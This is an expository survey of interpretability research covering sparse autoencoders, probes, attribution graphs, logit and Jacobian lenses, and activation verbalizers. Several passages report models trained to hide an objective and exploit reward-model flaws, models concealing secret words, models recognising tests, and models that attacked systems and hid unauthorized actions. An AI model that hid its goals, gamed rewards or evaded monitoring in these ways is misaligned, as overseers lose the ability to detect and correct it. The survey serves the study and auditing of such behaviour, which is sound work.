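Chanin and colleagues found dictionary items that seemed to represent "starts with S" and were active on most words starting with S. But one such item was not active on "short". The dictionary also had an item for the word "short", whose direction included the part that represents starting with S. The researchers call this *feature absorption*, because the specific item has absorbed part of the general one.

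The cause is the same incentive that produces a "blue square" item. If "starts with S" and "short" each had their own direction, rebuilding the activation for "short" would take two active items. If the "short" item also includes the "starts with S" direction, one is enough, provided the encoder learns to keep the general "starts with S" item off for that word. The language model may represent the first letter of "short" the same way it does for "sugar" or "seven", in which case the exception exists only in the dictionary.

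Absorption is harder to notice than the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues described. When a San Francisco feature splits into eleven narrower ones, a reader can see from their labels that they belong together. With absorption, the general feature remains, and its label and top examples still look right. To find the problem, someone has to search for words that should activate the feature but don't. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in many autoencoders and could not eliminate it by changing the dictionary size or the number of active features.

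This is a serious weakness for safety work. Someone might monitor an item labelled "deception" and find that it is active in every deceptive passage they try. But if the dictionary also has a specific item for, say, forged invoices, the general item might be inactive on those. A probe trained on labelled examples of deception can miss cases too, but its training does not reward leaving out cases that another item covers.

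### What an item does

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) tried to infer a feature's effect from the weights instead of from the text that activates it. They multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the language model's output matrix to find the tokens it makes more likely. They then checked whether the top tokens were related, as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust" are.

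In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the items passed this check. That fraction doesn't measure how many items have a meaning, because it depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set partly by eye. But the check did predict which items had larger effects on the model's output. Switching off an item that had passed changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. For comparable items that had failed, the median was 0.02 to 0.13.

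A feature that fails may still do something important. For example, it might change which earlier tokens an attention head attends to without favouring any particular next word. In Llama 3.1, features in early layers were mostly tied to the tokens the model had just read, and those in late layers to the tokens it was about to produce. A label based only on the text that activates a feature would not distinguish a feature that recognises "Monday" from one that predicts it.

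Autoencoder features that are active on a large share of all tokens are especially hard to label, and many researchers had regarded them as a failure of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which Sun, Stolfo and colleagues published in June 2025, argues that many of them reflect real functions. Some tracked a token's position in the text, and others affected how confident the model was about its next word. When the researchers removed these features' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, far fewer such features appeared. This suggests that, as the paper argues, they come from the language model, and that real features can be active often. A method designed to find rarely active features may therefore be a poor fit for part of what a model computes.

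### The part that no item explains

Every autoencoder also leaves some error in the rebuilt activations. Researchers could reasonably ignore this error for now if it were random noise or rare features that a larger dictionary would pick up.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, leaving an error. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a linear formula to predict this error from the original activation. They could predict about half of the error and more than 90% of the variation in its size, which would be impossible if it were noise. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so making the dictionary larger does not remove whatever makes those passages difficult.

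Researchers who study a model through its dictionary cannot see this remainder. It might not matter for most purposes, but they can only find out by testing whether a task depends on it.

### Are they better than a probe?

Sparse autoencoders could be useful despite all these faults, so researchers compared them on practical tasks with tools that need less compute. They began with the kind of detection that probes already do.

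In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with *sparse probes* on 113 datasets. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, while a sparse probe uses the strengths of a few selected dictionary items. If those items correspond to real concepts, a sparse probe should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by accidental patterns. The researchers therefore chose conditions that should favour sparse probes: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Sparse probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

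In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope the year before, reported a similar result for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. A probe restricted to a single dictionary item could not fit the training examples. With about 20 items, it did well on requests similar to the training examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

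The team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, which contained all the information that the dictionary had kept. This probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activations. The part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to rebuild apparently contained information that helped in recognising harmful intent. The team decided to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its research.

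### Steering against a plain instruction

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of methods on both concept detection and steering. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts per layer taken from the labels of Gemma Scope's autoencoder features. This should have helped the autoencoders, since they supposedly had a feature for every concept tested.

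For detection, a language model wrote responses with and without each concept. It also wrote harder examples, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the researchers changed the model's activations while it followed an ordinary instruction, and a judge model gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three:

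score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero. A model that talks only about the Golden Gate Bridge when asked for a recipe would therefore score badly, even if it were fluent.

Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either detection or steering. The best method for detection was one of the simplest, taking the difference between two average activations. For steering, prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning.

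The supervised methods could learn each concept from up to 144 examples, while the autoencoder had only an item that someone else's labelling procedure had matched to the concept. If the label was wrong, the item would fail even if the dictionary contained a better one. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this by using labelled data to choose and label the items. Autoencoders then steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning that trains a small number of added weights.

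This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated the dictionaries, partly because of poor labels. But needing labelled examples removes much of the practical advantage of searching a ready-made dictionary. Someone who has those examples can also subtract two averages, which takes a few seconds and needs no dictionary.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In all of these comparisons, the researchers knew in advance which concept they wanted. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that this is the wrong use for the method. A probe may be better at detecting harmful intent, but someone must first think to look for it.

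The argument explains the negative results without dismissing them, and it fits the best early examples, such as the "internal conflict" item that Templeton and colleagues found when they asked Claude to forget a word. Several of the faults also matter less for discovery. If an item leads a researcher to something unexpected, it matters little that another random seed would have produced a different dictionary, because the researcher can check the finding by other means. But the same faults make a failed search weak evidence of absence, since the relevant item may exist only in another run or may have failed to activate on the cases in question.

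*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic test of discovery. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first gave it invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws and to avoid admitting this. The model also began to exploit flaws that were described in the documents but that it had not been trained to exploit.

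Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped. An investigator could look at which features were active while the model answered, find one related to flaws in reward models, and read the training documents that activated it most strongly. The investigator didn't have to guess the objective first, so this is the kind of discovery Peng and colleagues have in mind.

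However, the exercise cannot show how much the autoencoder contributed. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the unsuccessful team had neither. Because the training data included documents that explicitly described the flaws, a team could find the flaws by searching the data for anything suspicious, without looking at any activations. Outside auditors rarely have a developer's training data, and if an objective arose by accident, the data might not contain documents describing it.

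## Attribution graphs: tracing features through a single prompt

Sparse autoencoders can show which features are active while a model answers, but not how those features led to one another or to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It used *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of which features influenced which others on one prompt.

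### Replacing the MLP blocks

MLP blocks make influence hard to trace. A single feature in the residual stream can affect thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response also depends on everything else in the stream. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the blocks with a *transcoder*, a sparse network that imitates them. A transcoder computes feature strengths in the same way as an autoencoder, but researchers train it to reproduce the block's output instead of its input:

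MLP(h) ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Like a neuron, each feature reads one pattern (its encoder row) and writes another (dᵢ). A transcoder usually has more features than the block has neurons, and only a few are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features. Each of its features reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

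The transcoder imitates the MLP imperfectly, so the researchers use unlabeled *error nodes* to add back the difference between their outputs on the prompt being studied. They keep the original attention blocks but fix how much each head attends to each token at the values recorded on that prompt. The substitute model then gives the same output as the original on that prompt.

The influence of one feature on another is now easy to calculate. Suppose a "Texas" feature has the encoder row (2, 1) and the constant −1, and three things write to a stream of two numbers:

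| Source | Strength | Direction written | Influence on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | (0.5, 0) | 4 × (0.5×2 + 0×1) = 4 |
| "State" feature | 2 | (0, 0.5) | 2 × (0×2 + 0.5×1) = 1 |
| Error node | 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5×2 + 0.5×1 = −0.5 |

The influences add up to 4.5, and subtracting 1 gives 3.5, the strength of the "Texas" feature. The graph has an arrow of weight 4 from "Dallas" to "Texas". Influence can also pass between tokens through attention heads. Because the researchers have fixed the attention patterns, this only multiplies the influence by more constants.

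The researchers work back from the output, then remove the nodes and arrows that contribute little to it. They label each remaining feature based on the text that activates it, and manually group features with related meanings and similar roles. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting diagrams are subjective simplifications.

The graph describes the substitute model, so it is a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers test it by changing the features' strengths in Claude itself, much as in activation patching, and checking whether other features and the output respond as the graph predicts. They label and group the features before they see the results.

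### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

The graph contains two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and this group then both promote "Austin". The shorter route runs from the Dallas features to "Austin" without going through the Texas features.

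Lindsey and colleagues tested the groups by inhibiting them, which meant setting their features to a negative multiple of their original strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and Claude answered with the capital of another state. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited the features for naming a capital directly, Claude gave an answer that was not a capital.

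They then drew a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, although some needed a larger change.

The swap is good evidence that Claude uses a representation of the state as an intermediate step, but it does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. The researchers' method of applying changes also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment, because it makes features before a chosen layer respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in Claude's output, which the method does not guarantee.

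### Planning a rhyme

In another case, Claude had to write a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Claude produces one word at a time, and Lindsey and colleagues expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the final word. They also promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.

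The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green" at one token after another. This changed the last word only at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features alone, Claude replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with that word. In a couplet about a bot named Claude, for example, the model wrote the line "who tried to be helpful and green".

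Together, the tests support the claim that Claude represented possible last words in advance and used them to shape the line. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Claude had not planned ahead or the transcoder had no feature for the word Claude was planning.

### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 has two sets of features working in parallel. One set estimates the size of the answer. In this set, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leads to another for a sum near 92. The other set finds the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

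To label these features, the researchers plotted each one's activity on 10,000 addition prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 would appear on such a plot as a diagonal band, and one for a pair of last digits as a regular grid of points.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got its answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in schools. They drew another graph for that conversation and found the same features for estimating the sum and finding its last digit. They suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's written account of its reasoning can therefore be inaccurate even when the answer is right and there is no reason for deception.

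The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. A graph of a single prompt could not have revealed this second use, but it gave the researchers a feature to look for in other text.

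### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what Claude computes. The cases are evidence that a mechanism exists, but they can't show how often Claude uses it. Working out the circuit behind one prompt also took hours of human effort, so it is hard to check many prompts.

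Error nodes are one reason a graph can fail. An error node can strongly influence the answer, but nobody can say what it represents, so any explanation that passes through it has a gap.

Another problem is that the graph shows the information an attention head moved from one token to another, but doesn't explain why the head attended to that token. In one case, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in French. Features for antonyms helped activate features for "large", seemingly partly by changing which tokens attention heads attended to. The graph could not show that step, and Lindsey and colleagues call the case a kind of counterexample to their method.

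An attribution graph describes only one prompt, because its attention patterns and errors are taken from that prompt. A connection that matters on one prompt may be weak or absent on another, even if the question is the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the groups that seemed to work across languages. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three graphs after pruning. The researchers had to run experiments on other prompts to make general claims about how Claude finds opposites, adds numbers or writes rhymes.

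### Circuits made of neurons

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder because they considered neurons too polysemantic to trace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B by looking for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent".

They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between two such sentences by how strongly a small change in that activation would affect the choice of verb. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and each extra unit of activation raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. The researchers kept the neurons with the highest scores and set the others to their average activations.

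When the researchers kept only about 200 neurons, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the right form of the verb. Removing just those neurons almost eliminated the preference. The circuit is a tiny part of Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly 460,000 neurons, each with a value at every token. It was about as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, but it needed no dictionary of features and left no reconstruction error.

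Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues traced this to two choices. Researchers had often used an MLP block's outputs, which don't correspond to individual neurons because the output matrix has mixed the neurons' activations together. Using the activations themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The remaining gap came from an unreliable method of estimating each neuron's importance, which required ten backward passes through the model. Its replacement, RelP, requires one and treats attention patterns and other nonlinear steps as fixed, as an attribution graph does.

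Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and the test sentences followed four templates. But Arora and colleagues also repeated the work on state capitals in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. The two-step route from Dallas to Austin can therefore be found in more than one company's models, and without a transcoder.

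### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons can do the same job as transcoder features, many of those features may closely match individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for *neuron features*, transcoder features that read and write nearly the same patterns as a single neuron. Both patterns had to have a cosine similarity with the neuron's of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis.

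Neuron features were rare in early layers but common in later ones. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, they made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the attribution graphs for every transcoder but one, where the share was about 38%.

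Shabalin and Piotrowski then ran Paulo and Belrose's stability test on pairs of transcoders with different random starting weights. These are the results for one layer of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters:

| Features in the dictionary | Neuron features found again | Other features found again |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Only about 22,000 features in the million-feature dictionary appeared in both runs. That is slightly more than the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative poles separately. Making a transcoder larger therefore adds many features, but few that would appear again in another training run.

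The other features also poorly imitated how the MLP responds to change. The researchers compared how small changes to the input would shift the transcoder's output and the real block's output, with a score of 1 meaning that the two shifts had the same direction. The full transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, while the other features scored about 0.05. This is a serious weakness in a tool for tracing causes, because a feature can help reproduce the block's usual output without reflecting how the block produces it.

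Transcoders did have some advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the 1,500 phrases they used, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. This almost never happened with neurons. Neurons' weaker activations also remained harder to interpret than those of transcoder features. In one example, Gemma used three polysemantic neurons to translate the Russian word for "red", while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. The researchers are not sure that the model itself uses all of these cleaner features.

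It is also unclear how far the results apply to Anthropic's graphs of Claude, which used a cross-layer transcoder, because the main experiments used transcoders that each replace one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined only two cross-layer transcoders, both for small models, and found that the features which relied most on writing to later layers resembled neurons least. The results do not undermine the experiments in which changing Texas to California changed Claude's answer, but they suggest that researchers could have found much of the late part of such a graph without training a transcoder, and that they should check the rest against a second training run.

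### Two laboratories change direction

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs belonged to a larger effort to break a model down completely into parts people can understand. By the end of 2026, two of the main laboratories pursuing this goal had made it a lower priority.

On 1 December 2025, after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that the team would try to solve specific problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely, and would measure progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on current models. They recommend starting with simple methods such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. They still see a place for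 research driven by curiosity, but warn that it can drift into unproductive tangents, and advise setting a time limit and checking the results on a proxy task.

Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its interpretability team had focused on decomposing models into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team is also studying what models do at other levels of abstraction.

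One reason is that developers can learn less from what a model writes if it does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions. Investigators need to know what led to such behaviour, and they can't wait for a complete account of the model. They also need tools that work on long, messy records of what a model did, but attribution graphs have worked best on short prompts.

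These arguments concern urgency and usefulness, and do not imply that full decomposition is impossible. One reader replied to DeepMind's statement on the Alignment Forum that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might have achieved less if they had considered only plans that would produce results within ten years. This is a good reason not to demand quick results from all research, but it applies equally to research that never leads anywhere, so it cannot show that decomposition in particular deserves more time.

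Cammarata argues for continuing because researchers can study neurons and circuits directly, and AI agents can now run the experiments on a large scale. Results from Arora and colleagues and from Shabalin and Piotrowski support part of this argument, since they suggest that researchers can trace at least some circuits without first training a dictionary. DeepMind made its decision before these results appeared. If they hold up in larger models, attempting full decomposition will take fewer resources than it seemed in 2025, although researchers will still have to explain what determines where attention heads attend and how millions of neurons work together.

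## Reading activations as words: from the logit lens to trained translators

A language model already has a part that turns activations into words: the output matrix, which it normally applies only after the last layer. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist applied this matrix to activations from earlier layers of GPT-2 XL. The method is known as the *logit lens*:

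lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

U is the output matrix, norm is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a normal run, the later layers add more vectors to h before this step. The logit lens skips those layers, so it shows what the model would predict if they added nothing.

### How the guesses change

Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was at first "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". In later layers it became the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess went from "million" to a comma, although the right answer was "billion". Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's final choice often ranked near the top.

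Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 XL correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the model before then. It may have been at the position of the first "plasma", where the lens kept ranking the word fairly high. Nostalgebraist warned that activations probably contain other information that scores over tokens cannot show.

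The lens also works much worse on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues got no sensible guesses from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21 on a sample passage. With two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top guess in more than half of the layers was often just the token the model had read.

The logit lens can be biased even when its guesses are sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages for GPT-Neo's real output. In most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, so the lens typically gave a token only 1/16 to 1/32 of the average probability it had in the real output. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

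Their *tuned lens* adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = lens(Ah + b)

The vector b approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix A accounts for directions whose meaning changes with depth. Training adjusts both to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better and with less bias than the logit lens.

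But training the lens to match the model's output can hide intermediate steps. Attribution graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku goes from Dallas to Texas before it reaches "Austin". If "Austin" is predictable from an activation that represents Texas, a tuned lens may learn to show "Austin" there instead of "Texas". Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead in this way, and they find it less useful than the logit lens for studying intermediate steps.

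### Words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find concepts that a model could put into words at some later point, even if it was not about to do so. They made a very small change to an activation and calculated how the final-layer activations would change at that token and every later one. A matrix called the Jacobian describes this relationship. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get one matrix J for each layer:

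Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. Suppose the stream has two numbers, and an activation of (1, 0) at layer 10 leads the model to write in French, but the output matrix computes the score for French along (0, 1). The logit lens then gives French a score of 0. If the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), J does the same, so applying J before the output matrix gives French a score of 1.

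In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in a range of layers was "orange". When the model was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the lens switched to the next piece of "crookedly".

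The researchers also asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of the "Rugby" direction, Claude said it had thought of rugby. This result is better evidence than a list of words, because it shows that the directions affect the answer.

They then split the vectors for various concepts into a part that 16 of the lens's directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large change to the remainder did so in 5%. Some difference was expected because the researchers had built the lens from effects on output tokens. But the result suggests that only a small part of a concept's representation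 can be available for the model to report.

Gurnee and colleagues compare that part to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Their practical results do not depend on the comparison. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "panic" when Claude's answers contained nothing similar. It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that Claude represented the scenario as a test.

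A ranked list of words doesn't show how the words are related. If the top entries are "Russian", "user" and "English", the model might represent the user as a Russian who writes in English, or as someone who wants an English text translated into Russian. The basic version of the lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. In roughly the first third of the model, its output is mostly noise.

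### Asking a model about an activation

A sentence can express relationships that a list leaves out, and language models are good at writing sentences. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, therefore insert an activation into a new prompt, in place of a token's embedding or at an intermediate layer, and have the model describe it. Neither method requires training, but the model has not been trained to process activations from its middle layers in this position or to describe them.

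*LatentQA* supplied the missing training by teaching a second model, the decoder, to answer questions about a model's activations. There was no answer key for activations, so it used generated examples in which part of the answer was known. For instance, a model might be told to talk like a pirate while its activations are stored during a conversation. The decoder is then trained to answer questions about those activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" It does not see the instruction, so it has to get the answer from the activations or guess. The decoder did better than competitive probes on several tasks with known answers.

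Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million training examples of more varied kinds. Besides questions about instructions, they included yes-or-no questions about texts and a task in which the model had to predict nearby words from an activation. An oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, which the researchers add to the placeholder's own activation h after an early layer:

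h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h before the addition. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to a fifth of its length. Without this rescaling, a long activation could outweigh everything else at that position.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, compared these methods on activations from the last token of short texts. They asked one question about each text's main point and one about a detail, and a judge model scored the answers. These are the average scores out of 100:

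| Method | Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | None | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| SelfIE | None | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| Activation Oracle | Questions and other tasks | 42.3 | 49.6 |
| LatentQA | Questions and answers | 47.5 | 51.6 |

Training clearly matters for recovering what a text was about, but finding something that isn't in the text is harder. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The best earlier interpretability method, based on the logit lens, found the word 4% of the time, and an oracle found it 21% of the time. For a different kind of secret, a hidden instruction in code, the improvement was smaller, from 52% to 59%.

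The oracle needed only one question, whereas the earlier methods used sequences of steps that people had tuned for each task. But writing "The secret is..." on the user's behalf and letting the model continue also worked well, without using any activations. The oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind on only two of the three types of secret.

### Rebuilding the activation from the text

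Question-and-answer training still depends on researchers to know the answers, and users still have to think of a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tried to remove both requirements. Their method trains two copies of the model under study. One, the *activation verbalizer*, turns an activation h into a text z. The other, the *reconstructor*, turns z back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of

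‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations. For each activation, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their rebuilt versions, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The finished translators reached 0.6 to 0.8.

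The formula does not require z to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. Some early runs did end in garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on about half a million summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone brought the share of variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4. During reinforcement learning, they also penalized large changes in how the verbalizer wrote.

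To test whether the descriptions contained a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor used seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

In one early success, descriptions of activations helped explain why a version of Claude Opus 4.6 from partway through its training sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, Russian came up in the descriptions long before Claude wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions suggested that Claude represented the user as a native Russian speaker. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", Claude still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left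 in the original language, and they found such examples in the data. To discover how Claude represented the user with an oracle or a probe, somebody would first have had to think of asking about the user's native language.

These descriptions take a lot of computation, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training a translator for the open model Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

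### The same tasks with old and new tools

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the 2025 auditing game, in which a model had a hidden motive to exploit flaws in reward models, this time with AI agents as the investigators. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data that had produced the motive found it in 12 to 15% of audits when they had a translator. With other tools, including sparse autoencoders, they found it in less than 3%.

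In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and this appeared in the descriptions of the model's activations as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's others.

The comparison wasn't quite even, because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and the autoencoder did not. The researchers trained both tools on general text that did not mention the invented flaws, but the verbalizer's weights already held what the model had learned about those flaws. When a description mentioned reward models, the verbalizer may have read this from the activation or partly supplied it from its own knowledge. The description would help an auditor either way, but it is evidence about what the activation contained only if the verbalizer read it from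 there.

The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for the hidden motive. A translator for a later layer described some of the model's habits but not the motive behind them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Even with these advantages, the agents failed in more than five out of six audits.

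Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the rhyme study, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to end a line with "rabbit". In Claude Opus 4.6, too, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited it, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions of the text into activations, and the researchers used the difference between the two, Δ, to steer Claude:

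h̃ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but the steering worked as intended only about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". In the original study, which used a different model and different poems, adding features for a planned word worked in 70% of cases.

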